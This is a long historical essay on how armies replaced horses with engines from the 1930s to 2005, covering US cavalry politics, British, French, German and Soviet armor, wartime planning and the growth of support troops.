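The verdict seems too hard on the chiefs before 1938. Tedesco shows that they controlled little. They had no money to buy vehicles, and the General Staff kept them at a distance from the unit at Fort Knox. Kromer was even willing to give up another horse regiment to turn the mechanized brigade into a division. He sent his plan to the General Staff in July 1937, but three years later the army still had no such division. Tedesco also admits there is little direct evidence that horsemen schemed against the first conversions.

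### John Herr and the Armored Force

The case against the cavalry's leadership is stronger after March 1938, when John Herr became Chief of Cavalry. Herr wanted more mechanized units, but he also wanted more horse units, and he refused to take men or animals from the horse units to build mechanized ones. In October 1938 he suggested that up to a quarter of the army should be cavalry. He kept asking for both kinds of unit even after the head of the General Staff's operations section told him that the chief of staff would never approve a new horse division but would support a mechanized one.

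In 1939 Herr defended the horse before Congress. Hayes quotes him as saying that horses and riders "had stood the acid test of war", and that no vehicle could cross the difficult country a horse could. Herr conceded in the same period that machines could carry out cavalry missions "to a very considerable extent", but he thought tanks should support mounted troops.

After Germany invaded Poland that September, Chaffee, by then a brigadier general commanding the mechanized brigade, cited the German success in proposing a mechanized division manned from the horse cavalry. Herr agreed to everything except giving up his men. The General Staff had no other source of men, and according to Tedesco, Herr's refusal effectively killed the plan. In February 1940 the General Staff asked Herr for 155 men from a horse regiment to form a small unit of combat cars. He let them go as a temporary measure and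 warned that he would bitterly oppose any further loss.

Herr also tried to combine horse and mechanized cavalry. He had the army test regiments in which one squadron rode in scout cars and on motorcycles while trailers carried another squadron's horses to the battlefield. In the trials of spring 1940, the horse and mechanized units ended up so far apart that one commander doubted they could work as a team.

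In May 1940, as German armored divisions were overrunning France, the mechanized brigade and a temporary brigade of infantry tanks overran a horse cavalry division in maneuvers in Louisiana. On May 25, Chaffee, the senior infantry tank officers and the head of the operations section met in a high school basement in Alexandria and agreed to ask for a separate armored branch. They did not invite Herr or the Chief of Infantry, though both were nearby. The chief of staff, George Marshall, accepted the proposal within about two weeks, and on July 10 the War Department announced the Armored Force, with Chaffee in command. It began with fewer than a thousand light tanks, according to Hayes.

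Herr's obstruction probably delayed the army's mechanization by less than two years, from October 1938 to July 1940, and he was not the only cause of that delay. The previous chief of staff, Malin Craig, changed his mind several times about the size of the new unit, and his logistics chief thought one mechanized brigade was enough. A lack of money and obsolete vehicles better explain the slow progress in the ten years before Herr took office. Officers' love of horses mattered most at the end of the period, when the army had usable combat cars and needed the cavalry's men to crew them.

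### Britain, France and Germany

The British army was also short of money, but it began to mechanize first. In 1919 the cabinet told the armed services to assume that there would be no major war for ten years, and from 1928 it renewed that assumption daily. The army's net budget fell by 25 percent between 1922–23 and 1925–26, and its spending was lowest in 1932. Kuo notes in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021) that into the early 1930s a single experimental medium tank could cost more than the annual budget for experimenting with tanks.

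Britain nevertheless formed the Experimental Mechanized Force in 1927, which Kuo calls the first fully mechanized combat brigade in the world. In 1928 the army replaced the horses of two cavalry regiments, the 11th Hussars and the 12th Lancers, with armored cars. Most other regular cavalry regiments gave up their horses in the second half of the 1930s. Their officers were as fond of polo as the Americans were, but the regiments kept their names and traditions, which probably made the change easier to accept.

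Lack of money had the opposite effect in Britain because Fuller and Liddell Hart had presented the tank as a way to save money. Their small mechanized army appealed to generals who had an empire to police and too few battalions. American reformers were asking for money on top of what the existing army cost, and Congress had no empire of comparable size to worry about.

In France, by contrast, General Maxime Weygand began turning a horse cavalry division into the first light mechanized division in 1933, with tanks, armored cars and infantry in trucks. It had all the arms it needed to fight on its own, two years before Germany formed its first armored divisions. But its main job was to scout and screen for the rest of the army. French manuals described battle as a series of controlled advances in which artillery prepared each step and infantry took the ground. Most French tanks went to battalions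 that supported the infantry and moved at its pace. France also kept cavalry divisions that combined a horse brigade with a mechanized one, a mixture much like Herr's.

French generals preferred carefully scheduled attacks because their army consisted largely of short-service conscripts and reservists, who could learn them more easily than improvised ones. France also intended to hold a fortified frontier while it mobilized, so its government saw little need for an armored force that could strike deep into Germany.

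The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers and banned it from having tanks. German officers trained with dummy tanks and ran a secret tank school with the Soviet Union. Kuo finds that by 1932 the army had committed to using tanks together with infantry, artillery and engineers that could keep up with them. This approach was largely a faster version of the infantry tactics Germany had developed in the trenches in 1918. Germany formed its first three panzer (armored) divisions in October 1935, when it had only light tanks.

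These armies organized their tanks very differently, partly because of the war each expected to fight. Which branch controlled the tanks explains much of the remaining difference, while technology and budgets do not explain it.

| Army | War it mainly prepared for | Who controlled the tanks | Result by the middle of 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Defense of the Americas and Pacific possessions | Infantry by law, cavalry under another name | Two separate brigades, merged into the Armored Force in July |
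| Britain | Policing an empire, with a possible war in Europe | A separate tank corps, merged with the mechanized cavalry in 1939 | Armored divisions with many tanks and little infantry |
| France | Defense of a fortified frontier | Infantry and cavalry, each for its own purposes | Light mechanized divisions, late heavy armored divisions, and many tanks spread among the infantry |
| Germany | War with Poland and France | A new branch inside an expanding army | Ten panzer divisions that combined all arms |

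Infantrymen who controlled tanks used them to support infantry advances. Cavalrymen used them to scout and to attack flanks, and Britain's separate tank corps came to believe that tanks could win battles alone. The German army had no established tank branch to defend an earlier view of how to use tanks, because the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden one.

### When reformers win the argument

Kuo argues that the British army listened to its reformers too readily, contrary to the usual lesson of this history, which is that armies should listen to them sooner. In his theory, an army whose commitments grow while its resources shrink is likely to gamble on a new method of fighting. Its officers become receptive to radical proposals, interpret weak evidence favorably, and hurry. They let older skills decay to free resources for the new method before they know whether it works.

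Kuo's test case is the British tank formations of 1919 to 1939 and how they fared against German and Italian troops in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942. The British trials did not go well. In the main exercise of 1927, the Experimental Mechanized Force tried to seize high ground, but an infantry division marched through the night and got there first. In 1928 the same division, reinforced with some tanks, guns and cavalry, held the force to a draw. In 1934 a larger mechanized force set out to raid an unmechanized division's rear. The defenders sent troops in motor vehicles behind it and blocked its retreat with mines and antitank guns.

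Tank advocates had an answer for each setback. When umpires let flags represent antitank guns, Liddell Hart objected that flags were "cheap to provide and easy to wave", while no division could afford enough real guns. Tank officers blamed the defeat of 1934 on the commander, although he was the one who had wanted more infantry and artillery with the tanks. The army continued to move toward armored divisions built around all-tank brigades. The last prewar design had only one infantry battalion, whereas wartime divisions eventually had four.

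In the desert the British usually had more tanks, infantry and guns than their opponents, but they lost repeatedly until the summer of 1942. The German commander, Erwin Rommel, drew British tanks toward concealed antitank guns and saved his own tanks for softer targets. Shelling could have suppressed those guns, but the British armored divisions had left most of their artillery and infantry behind and had little practice working with either. After the defeat at Gazala in June 1942, the British commander, Claude Auchinleck, partly blamed the armor's failure to cooperate with the other arms.

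His successor, Bernard Montgomery, spent almost two months retraining the army in methods that a veteran of 1918 would have recognized. At the Second Battle of El Alamein that autumn, artillery shelled the enemy's guns and then laid a moving barrage, and infantry advanced behind it in short steps. Montgomery had predicted about 13,000 casualties, and the army suffered 13,110. Kuo regards this return to older methods as the best sign that the original innovation had done harm.

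Kuo's argument has gaps. At El Alamein the British had roughly twice as many tanks as their opponents, including new American Shermans, and Rommel was short of fuel, so retraining was only one of several changes. Kuo also describes the British process as rushed, which fits poorly with seven years of trials and a director of exercises who deliberately looked for the tanks' weaknesses. The comparison with Germany depends on how one measures desperation. Kuo puts the German army under less pressure than the British, but in the 1920s it had 100,000 men and no tanks to defend the country against France and Poland. He acknowledges that the German case is an illustration and not a direct test.

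Kuo's rebuttal of the money explanation is more convincing. The German army had even less experience with tanks than the British and no medium tank to train on, yet it kept its infantry and artillery working closely with its tanks. By August 1939 Britain was also building more tanks each month than Germany. So a shortage of tanks cannot explain why the British expected tanks to fight alone.

In his dissertation, Kuo (2022) concludes that the capabilities an army loses while innovating may matter as much as those it gains. It is hard to know beforehand which losses will matter. Herr and the British critics of the all-tank brigade both defended traditional skills against a fashionable machine. The American army has hardly missed the mounted pistol charge, but the British army had to relearn how to coordinate infantry and artillery in the middle of a war. The American maneuvers of 1936 offered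 a clue about which skills would still be needed. The commander of the mechanized regiment found that he needed more riflemen, especially at night and in close country. He did not report needing more horses, and the results from the horse regiment that worked with him were ambiguous.

### What a forecaster could have seen in 1930

In 1930, a country's access to engines was a poor guide to how soon its army would give up the horse. The United States had the best access but was far from the first to do so. The opinions of cavalry officers were not a much better guide. British and American officers praised the horse in similar terms, but the British regiments lost their horses years earlier.

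An army's budget for new vehicles was a better guide to how soon it would replace its horses than its total budget was. So was the existence of a permanent unit whose officers' careers depended on tanks. By 1930 Britain had a tank corps, had held two seasons of trials, and had converted two cavalry regiments from horses to vehicles. The American army had a mechanization plan but no money for it, and the law assigned all its tanks to the infantry. On that evidence, a careful forecaster would have correctly expected Britain to start replacing its horses first.

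The same forecaster would probably have missed Germany's mechanization, because Germany had no legal tanks to count. But the forecaster could have seen that no important German party accepted the treaty's limits on the army, and predicted that Germany would mechanize part of its army quickly if those limits fell. An army growing from 100,000 men could form armored divisions without closing as many old units to find crews, a trade-off that had stalled the American cavalry. Nobody in 1930 could have known when the limits would fall. Hitler took power in January 1933, and the first panzer divisions followed in less than three years.

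## 1939–1945: how war sped up mechanization and supply limited it

Germany's defeat of France in June 1940 settled most of the argument over whether armies should group tanks in large formations of their own. In July the United States created its Armored Force, and the Soviet Union began to rebuild tank corps it had broken up the previous winter. From then on every large army wanted more armored divisions than it could equip and supply, so shortages limited mechanization more than officers' opinions did.

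The shortages differed between armies. Germany lacked trucks and fuel. The Soviet Union had more tanks than any other country but could not keep them running. The United States could build vehicles faster than it could ship them.

### Germany's horse-drawn infantry

Most of the German army moved on foot. Panzerworld's *Horses in the German Army* reproduces the High Command's figures for March 1, 1939, which appear to describe the army at its mobilized strength. The army had 3.7 million men, 590,000 horses, 124,000 trucks and fewer than 5,000 armored vehicles. It had nearly five horses for every truck, compared with more than ten in the British army at the end of 1918. The branch that manned the tanks had 33,000 people, less than 1 percent of the army, although panzer divisions also included infantry, gunners and engineers from other branches.

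A German infantry division had almost 18,000 men, 4,800 horses and about 670 trucks. Most of the trucks belonged to its supply and medical services. Its three infantry regiments had 1,425 horses and a few dozen motorcycles, but no cars or trucks.

The force that invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, had three million Germans and half a million allied troops, with 600,000 vehicles and 625,000 horses, according to Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe*. It had nearly twice as many motor vehicles as the whole German army had in March 1939, but also more horses, because new divisions needed transport faster than factories could build trucks. The force was about half mechanized by a count of vehicles and horses, but most of its soldiers traveled on foot.

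The armored and motorized divisions drove ahead to surround the Soviet armies. The infantry, whose horse-drawn guns and wagons could cover about 30 kilometers a day, fell well behind within weeks.

Germany used about 2.75 million horses and mules during the war, with an average of 1.1 million at any one time. *Kamerad Pferd*, a Hungarian article on the army's horse troops, finds that German ground forces were never more than 17 percent motorized, that units taking part in operations were only 10 percent motorized, and that the army came to depend more on horses as the war went on. Even the cavalry grew, from one brigade in 1939 to six divisions in February 1945.

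### Why Germany could not replace its horses

Germany started the war with too few civilian trucks, while the United States had most of the world's motor vehicles. An army that mobilizes in a hurry takes vehicles from businesses and farms, and it then relies on the factories and mechanics that built and serviced them.

The German army was short of trucks, so it took whatever it could find, including civilian models and vehicles captured in France. Historians commonly estimate that it used about 2,000 types of vehicle in the invasion of the Soviet Union. French trucks needed French parts for repairs, so capturing them increased the army's total number of vehicles more than the number it could keep in use.

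Germany was also short of fuel and rubber. It had little oil, and the British blockade cut off most imports by sea. German chemical plants made gasoline and rubber from coal, but at high cost, and the air force and navy also wanted the fuel. More trucks would have meant less fuel for each truck.

The invasion made all of these shortages worse. The objectives lay 1,000 to 1,500 kilometers from the starting line, and Soviet railroads used a different gauge, so German trains could not run on them until engineers converted the track. Trucks had to carry supplies the rest of the way on bad roads. According to Megargee, the number of working transport vehicles fell by 25 to 30 percent in the first month. At that rate, a supply column of 100 trucks would have had between 34 and 42 left after three months without repairs or replacements.

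The generals had expected to win in eleven to fourteen weeks, so they had not planned for such losses to continue. By late July the armies were reporting shortages of fuel and ammunition. In October rain turned the roads to mud and stopped most supplies. In early November the average infantry division was down to 65 percent of its strength and the average armored division to 35 percent. The armored divisions had done much of the hardest fighting, but they also depended far more on fuel, parts and roads.

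Using horses in place of motor vehicles took a lot of feed and labor. A hard-working horse needed up to 12 pounds of grain a day, so 625,000 horses could eat about 3,400 metric tons a day. Six men needed at least an hour to harness a six-horse gun team. In December 1941 and January 1942 alone, 179,000 horses died. But horses did not need gasoline, and Germany could take more of them from farms, including farms in the countries it occupied.

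German output of tanks and similar armored guns rose about fivefold between 1941 and 1944, but the army did not become more mechanized in the later part of that period. Armored and mechanized divisions made up 16 percent of the total in both November 1943 (52 of 322) and November 1944 (42 of 264). From May 1944 Allied bombers attacked the plants that made synthetic fuel, so Germany was short of gasoline just as its tank production peaked.

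### The Soviet tank corps

The Soviet Union had plenty of tanks but was short of other equipment and supplies. It formed its first mechanized corps in 1932, before any other country had tank formations that large, and later renamed them tank corps. Two of them ran short of fuel and crowded the roads during the occupation of eastern Poland in September 1939. In November the high command decided to break up the corps and spread their tanks among smaller units.

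The fall of France led the Soviet Union to change its mind about mechanized corps. It ordered nine new ones in 1940 and twenty more early in 1941. Each was supposed to have about 36,000 men and 1,031 tanks, so the 29 corps would have needed almost 30,000 tanks. The Red Army had about 23,000 in June 1941, compared with roughly 3,500 in the German invasion force.

Many of the Soviet tanks were old and needed repair, and factories had stopped making parts for some models. The new corps also lacked trucks, radios, recovery tractors and trained mechanics. One corps in Ukraine drove about 500 kilometers in the first days of the war and, according to its commander, left up to half of its tanks and other equipment by the roadside. By mid-July the high command had decided to abolish the mechanized corps.

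The Red Army was among the most mechanized in the world when Germany invaded, but it then turned back to horses. It went from 13 cavalry divisions at the time of the invasion to about 80 small ones by December 1941. The country still had some 21 million horses, and a mounted division needed little from the factories, which were being moved east.

In the spring of 1942 the Soviet high command formed tank corps again, but made them much smaller. By that summer a corps had fewer than 8,000 men and about 170 tanks, about a sixth of the number its predecessor was supposed to have. Its commander could control it by radio and had a better chance of keeping it supplied. Later in the year the army added new mechanized corps with more infantry.

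American trucks then extended the range of these formations, allowing Soviet forces to operate up to 350 kilometers from the nearest working railroad, much farther than horse-drawn transport allowed. By 1945 cavalry had declined to its prewar strength, and much of what remained fought alongside tanks. The later corps did more with fewer tanks partly because they had better support, but also because Soviet commanders had gained experience and the Germans had weakened. Still, the failure of 1941 shows that the number of tanks an army owned was a poor measure of how much fighting those tanks could do.

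### The Victory Program of 1941

The United States had plenty of vehicles, fuel and mechanics, and its army left an unusually detailed forecast of its own composition. In the summer of 1941, President Roosevelt wanted to know how much the country would have to produce to defeat its likely enemies. The answer depended on what sort of army it would raise, which Major Albert Wedemeyer of the War Department's planning staff had to estimate before the country entered the war.

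Wedemeyer had spent two years at the German war academy, where he and his fellow students read Fuller. *Detailed Planning*, a chapter on how he wrote the plan, traces his reasoning. He expected the Axis to have 400 to 500 divisions (formations of roughly 15,000 soldiers) in Europe by July 1943. Planners normally wanted twice the enemy's numbers before attacking, which would have required 700 to 900 divisions and about 25 million men. He also assumed the worst case for allies, in which the Soviet Union was effectively out of the war and Britain could send no more than a million well-equipped troops to the continent.

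The United States could not raise an army of that size and still run its factories. Wedemeyer estimated that it could find about 8.5 million men for the army, including some 2 million for its air forces. He concluded that aircraft, armor and speed would have to make up for the shortage of men. He allowed one support soldier for every soldier in a combat division, for a total of 30,000 people per division.

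His plan came to 215 divisions, though Matloff's *The 90-Division Gamble* gives 213 and *Strategic Inventory* gives about 217. *Strategic Inventory* describes the planned army as consisting mainly of air, armored and motorized forces.

The table compares the plan in *Detailed Planning* with Matloff's count for the end of 1942 and the final composition in *The Organization of Ground Combat Troops* (Greenfield, Palmer and Wiley, 1987). A motorized division here is an infantry division with enough trucks of its own to carry everyone at once. Wedemeyer sometimes lists these divisions as mechanized.

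| Type of division | Planned, 1941 | Active, end of 1942 | Active, March 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armored | 61 (28%) | 14 (19%) | 16 (18%) |
| Motorized infantry | 61 (28%) | 4 (5%) | 0 |
| Standard infantry | 54 (25%) | 52 (70%) | 66 (74%) |
| Airborne | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Mountain | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Cavalry | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Type not given | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 215 | 74 | 89 |

The 18 divisions without a type were meant to defend the Americas and outlying possessions, or to be assembled from separate battalions. Armored and motorized divisions together made up 57 percent of the plan but only 18 percent of the army the country finally raised.

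The plan looks much more accurate without its reserve. Wedemeyer put 53 of the 61 armored divisions and 51 of the 61 motorized ones into a strategic reserve, which the army would call up only if the war required it. The three field armies he wanted to prepare for Europe had 57 divisions, 8 of them (14 percent) armored. The United States ended up with twice that number of armored divisions and a slightly higher share. So the forecast was badly wrong about the largest army the country might need, and it somewhat underestimated the armor needed at the start.

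Wedemeyer also overestimated how far Germany would mechanize. He thought it could maintain at most 300 divisions, of which as many as 90 would be armored or mechanized. In November 1943 Germany had 322 divisions, but only 52 were armored or mechanized.

### From 61 armored divisions to 16

The army had 45 fewer armored divisions than planned, mostly because the whole army was smaller. If the planned 28 percent of the final 89 divisions had been armored, there would have been 25. The smaller army therefore accounts for 36 of the 45 missing divisions, and a lower share of armored divisions accounts for the other 9.

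The army formed fewer divisions than Wedemeyer had planned mainly because each one took up far more people than he had allowed. His final figures gave the ground army 6.7 million people, including those who ran bases and training camps at home. At the end of 1944 the army had about 5.7 million outside the air forces, 15 percent fewer. At his ratio of people to divisions, that would still have been enough for about 180 divisions. But the army was using 50,000 enlisted men for each division by September 1942, and over 60,000 by the end of 1944.

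The extra people included antiaircraft gunners, truck drivers, hospital staff, dock workers, instructors and recruits waiting for an assignment. Many worked on supply lines across two oceans. The staff officer in charge of the army's manpower plan said in 1942 that he could not cut service units unless American soldiers agreed to live on rice.

This shift shows up in the tooth-to-tail ratio, the number of combat troops relative to supply and support troops. In November 1942 the army planned to have 39 service troops for every 100 in ground combat units, but by March 1945 it had 76. Greenfield and colleagues report that by then the service units behind the combat zone had almost as many people as all the divisions combined.

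Civilian industry also needed workers. American officials thought in late 1942 that the armed forces could take at most 10.5 million people, or 7.8 percent of the population, without serious harm to the economy. Germany had 10.9 percent of its population in uniform. The American limit was lower because the country was also making weapons for its allies, so drafting factory workers meant fewer weapons for the British and Soviet armies as well as its own.

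Shipping also limited how many divisions the army could use overseas. In September 1942 planners estimated that they could have at most 4.17 million troops and 88 divisions overseas by the end of 1944, or 61 divisions if submarines kept sinking ships at the current rate. The army had little reason to train many more divisions than it could ship. By the end of 1944 it had 4.93 million troops overseas but only 80 divisions. The planners had underestimated how many troops could be shipped and overestimated the share who would belong to combat divisions.

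The war also went better than Wedemeyer had assumed. At first the forecasts rose, because planners added the divisions they thought they would need against Japan. In September 1942 the War Department's estimate reached about 350 divisions, more than the country could have raised. But the Soviet army held, and Allied air power grew. In June 1943 a War Department committee recommended stopping at the 88 divisions that already existed, about a quarter of the estimate nine months earlier. The army soon added two more and later disbanded one.

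Matloff calls the decision to stay at 90 divisions a gamble. In May 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked the chief of staff, George Marshall, whether the army should form new divisions before the invasion of France. Marshall said no, citing Soviet numbers, Allied control of the air and the quality of American units. After the German attack in the Ardennes that December, the army sent its last divisions overseas, leaving no reserve at home. The army still won, but Matloff doubts it could have if the Soviet army had not fought so well.

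### Why the armored share fell

General Lesley McNair, who commanded the Army Ground Forces, which trained combat troops in the United States, did much to change the mix. McNair thought armored divisions were good for pursuing a beaten enemy but an inefficient way to fight one that was still intact. He calculated in October 1943 that only 5,190 people in an armored division belonged to its tank and infantry units, while 5,747 supported them. He proposed keeping ten armored divisions and breaking up the other six.

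The War Department kept all sixteen armored divisions, but when it considered adding 15 divisions in late 1943, it wanted 14 of them to be infantry and none to be armored. As late as February 1944, McNair wrote that "whether armor will pay its freight remains to be seen." After June 1944 the department had to send infantry divisions to Europe faster than it had expected, which supports McNair's view that the original plan had too few of them.

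Greenfield and colleagues wrote their studies at McNair's headquarters, from its records, so they present his arguments more fully than those of the armored officers. The army used tanks more widely than the number of armored divisions suggests. By March 1945 it had 60 tank battalions outside the armored divisions, slightly more than inside them, and these separate battalions usually fought alongside infantry divisions. McNair had favored keeping battalions separate so that commanders could move them to wherever they were most useful.

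The American armored share of 18 percent was close to Germany's 16 percent for armored and mechanized divisions, even though the United States had far more fuel and trucks. A shortage of machines therefore can't fully explain why neither share was higher. Both armies still needed large numbers of ordinary infantry to attack through woods and towns and to hold the ground they took. They differed most in the other four-fifths of their divisions. American infantry divisions in Europe had motor transport and no horses, while in 1943 a German infantry division had about 2,650 horses in its supply train alone.

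### What happened to the motorized divisions

The 61 motorized divisions were supposed to follow the armored divisions and hold what they captured. In 1942 the army ordered five infantry divisions to become motorized divisions and planned to convert five more in 1943. Only the 4th Division received all its equipment.

The problem with a motorized division was the shipping space it needed. It had almost 3,000 vehicles, over 1,000 more than a standard infantry division under McNair's reduced tables. It took up about 60,000 tons of shipping, compared with 32,000 for the infantry division, and its tires used 318 tons of rubber, compared with 166. Rubber was so short in May 1942 that the army expected to cut its use of motor vehicles by 20 to 33 percent. In August 1942 the army earmarked the motorized 4th Division for shipment overseas, but no overseas commander asked for it in the months that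 followed. A motorized division needed as much shipping space as an armored division and had far less striking power.

McNair proposed keeping the trucks in a shared pool. A standard infantry division had motor vehicles for its guns and supplies, so it needed extra trucks only to move all its riflemen at once. Six truck companies with 48 trucks each could do that and took up about 15,000 tons of shipping.

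Suppose an army has ten infantry divisions and rarely needs to move more than two of them quickly. Ten motorized divisions would require 600,000 tons of shipping. Ten standard divisions and a shared pool of trucks to move two of them would require 350,000. The tonnage saved would be enough to ship seven more infantry divisions. But with the pool, a commander who suddenly needed to move five divisions would not have enough trucks.

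The War Department's operations staff at first opposed converting the motorized divisions back to standard infantry because it wanted infantry that could keep up with the tanks. It gave way in February 1943, on the condition that armored divisions receive more infantry of their own. The army converted all the motorized divisions except the 4th in March, and converted the 4th after the European command reported in June that it had no plans to use a motorized division. Greenfield and colleagues write that nobody later regretted losing these divisions. Their evidence includes the 18th Infantry Regiment, which crossed northern France at more than 30 miles a day without extra trucks by riding on tanks, tank destroyers and the vehicles that pulled the howitzers.

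The forecast of 61 motorized divisions was therefore completely wrong about the number of units, but American infantry became about as mobile as Wedemeyer had wanted. By 1945 the army could move almost any infantry division by motor vehicle when it had to. A forecaster who counted only the divisions labeled "motorized" would have wrongly concluded that motorization had failed.

### What an order could change and what it could not

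War quickly changed how armies organized and what they bought. In July 1940 the American army had two brigades with tanks, and by the end of 1942 it had 14 armored divisions. American factories built about 330 tanks in 1940, nearly 25,000 in 1942 and about 29,500 in 1943. The Soviet high command abolished its mechanized corps in the summer of 1941 and was forming smaller ones by the following spring. Governments could make these changes with orders and money once they had decided to prioritize tanks.

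Getting the new formations into battle took much longer. The army allowed a year to train a division, and then the division had to wait for ships. No division left the American continent in the five months from November 1942, because air and service units took most of the shipping space. No infantry or armored division formed after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 went overseas until December 1943. The number of armored divisions stopped growing in 1943, the year American tank production peaked. Many of the tanks went to allies, to separate battalions or to replace losses, so a forecaster relying on production figures alone would have expected far more armored divisions.

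Repairs also limited how many vehicles the army could support. McNair's best data suggested one repair for every 700 miles a vehicle drove in the field. An infantry regiment had about 260 vehicles. If each drove 20 miles a day, the regiment's mechanics would face seven or eight repairs daily, not counting combat damage. Adding vehicles therefore required more mechanics, parts and shipping. In October 1942 the War Department told its commands to aim for 20 percent fewer motor vehicles and 15 percent fewer people in their units.

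The army went much further in that direction in 1943, when it formed three light divisions for mountains and jungles that relied on handcarts, mules and small trucks. According to McNair, equipment for eight light divisions would need 54,000 tons of shipping, compared with 173,000 for five standard divisions. Two of the light divisions maneuvered against each other in the California mountains from February to April 1944. The handcarts exhausted the men, and the infantry regiments had to assign between a third and half of their combat soldiers to building trails and carrying supplies. The army converted both divisions back to standard infantry and sent them overseas in early 1945.

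## 1945–2000: the horse disappears and the soldier does not

Horses still pulled many of the guns and supply wagons in Europe in 1945, but by about 1960 the continent's large armies had almost none. Trucks and fuel were plentiful again. Demobilization probably helped, because an army that had disbanded most of its divisions needed far fewer trucks to motorize the rest. In 1957 the Soviet army began turning its rifle divisions into motor rifle divisions, which carried all their infantry in vehicles. In 1960 the American army received the M113, a tracked armored carrier, and eventually bought thousands of them.

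### The last horses and mules

Armies gave up their mounted troops at different times. The Yorkshire Dragoons, the last British regiment to serve on horseback in the Second World War, lost their horses in the Middle East in 1942. The American 1st Cavalry Division gave up its horses in 1943 and then fought on foot, but in March 1945 the army still listed it as a cavalry division, the only one it had. The Soviet Union kept cavalry divisions until the mid-1950s. Switzerland abolished its mounted dragoons only in 1973, although more than 400,000 people had signed a petition to save them.

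Pack animals lasted longer, because a mule can carry a load up a path too steep or narrow for a truck. The American army used thousands of mules in the mountains of Italy during the war. It disbanded its last two mule units in 1956, by which time helicopters could do much of their work. The British army kept a troop of pack mules in Hong Kong into the 1970s, and Italy auctioned off the last mules of its Alpine troops in 1993. At the end of the century, Germany still had pack animals for its mountain infantry, and India still used them to supply posts in the Himalayas.

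A few armies brought the horse back. Portugal raised mounted troops in Angola in 1966, and Rhodesia raised a mounted unit in 1975. Both were fighting guerrillas in country with few roads, where riders could follow tracks quietly and cover more ground than men on foot. These units were small, and neither lasted long after its war ended.

Someone who predicted in 1930 that engines would replace every animal in the army would have been right about nearly everything except some mountain paths, where armies kept using animals. The change took about thirty more years in the large European armies.

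### Replacing animals and replacing people

Armies used horses to move riders and loads. Once trucks could do that better, armies had no other work for horses and stopped buying them. When a truck replaced a six-horse gun team, the army no longer needed the horses or two of the three drivers, but it could retrain those drivers as mechanics, radio operators or gunners. It also needed as many infantry as before, because trucks carried soldiers but did none of their work after they got out.

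Engines alone did little to reduce the need for people, as the size of the American army shows. It had about 1.53 million soldiers in 1953 and 1.57 million in 1968, when it also had thousands of helicopters. By 1974 it had shrunk to about 780,000, but the withdrawal from Vietnam and the end of the draft explain that cut better than any new machine does.

### More support for each fighter

Engines changed what soldiers did more than how many of them an army needed. *The Other End of the Spear* (McGrath, 2007), a study for the US Army, traced the tooth-to-tail ratio, the ratio of combat to noncombat troops, in American forces overseas from 1918 to 2005. McGrath counted infantry, tank crews, artillery, combat engineers and attack helicopter units as combat troops. He classified each company by its main function and counted the headquarters and supply troops inside combat battalions as noncombat.

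| Force | Combat | Logistics and base support | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1918 | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| Europe, 1945 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Korea and Japan, 1953 | 33% | 43% | 24% |
| Vietnam, 1968 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| West Germany, 1974 | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Persian Gulf, 1991 | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| Iraq, 2005, soldiers only | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 2005, with contractors | 25% | 57% | 18% |

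In 1918 there was slightly less than one noncombat soldier for each combat soldier. From 1953 on, there were usually two or three. McGrath counts about two for Vietnam, so the often-quoted figure of ten is far too high.

Part of the reason is that the trucks carrying fuel and parts to other vehicles need drivers, fuel and mechanics of their own. According to McGrath, an American infantry division in 1945 had about 20 logistics soldiers for every 100 combat soldiers, while an armored division had 36. Later vehicles often needed even more support. The M1 tank, which entered service in 1980, used three times as much fuel as the M60 it replaced.

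But vehicles explain only part of the change between the world wars. The combat share fell by 14 percentage points from 1918 to 1945, with headquarters accounting for 8 of those points and logistics for 6. Some of the growth in logistics was also unrelated to vehicles, because the army of 1944 had to land under fire and rebuild the French ports and railroads, which had been working when the army of 1918 arrived.

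Horses had needed a lot of support too. Logistics troops made up 14 percent of the American infantry division both in 1918, when animals pulled most of its guns and wagons, and in 1945, when trucks had replaced them. The 1945 figure understates the support the division needed, because the army had moved many of its trucks and repair units into outside pools. Still, replacing a wagon driver with a truck driver doesn't by itself increase the share of troops in support roles. That share grows when an army adds vehicles to do things it had not done before, such as carrying all its infantry or giving them armor.

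McGrath nevertheless attributes the largest shift in the ratio to mass motorization. He traces some of the growth in headquarters to McNair's policy of pooling units outside the divisions, which saved shipping but required headquarters to command the pooled units. In Europe, the headquarters of pooled units and separate battalions had about 145,000 soldiers, 42 percent of all headquarters troops there.

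After the war, headquarters grew even faster. The American armored division went from 10,670 soldiers in 1945 to 15,059 in 1974. Of the 4,389 soldiers it gained, 3,014 were in headquarters, 845 in logistics and only 530 in combat jobs. Radios and, later, computers let commanders take in more information, and commanders added staff to process it.

The ratio also depends on politics and on who gets counted. In 1974 Senator Sam Nunn won a law that made the army replace support troops in Europe with combat troops, and headquarters made up a smaller share of later deployments. In 2005, combat troops made up 40 percent of the American soldiers in Iraq, about the same as in 1945. Civilian contractors had taken over many support jobs, however, and counting them and the bases in Kuwait cuts the share to 25 percent.

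From the beginning, planners underestimated how many support troops they would need. In 1917 the American army first expected support units to make up 20 percent of its force in France. It raised the estimate to 33 percent that September, and the actual share at the armistice was 32 percent.

### Mechanized armies against insurgents

When more of an army works in support, fewer soldiers are left to walk through villages and talk to people. Lyall and Wilson (2009) argue in *Rage Against the Machines* that this is a major reason governments became worse at defeating insurgents. They compiled data on 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths and in which the insurgents relied mainly on guerrilla tactics. Great powers won 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent after it. The win rate of other states fell similarly, from 80 percent to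 33 percent.

Nineteenth-century armies took much of their food and fodder from the people around them, often by force. In the process they learned the local language and found out who held power and who might inform on the rebels. A mechanized army brings its fuel and parts from home, has fewer infantry and often lives on large bases. Lyall and Wilson argue that such an army struggles to tell insurgents from everyone else, punishes the wrong people and drives them to join the rebels.

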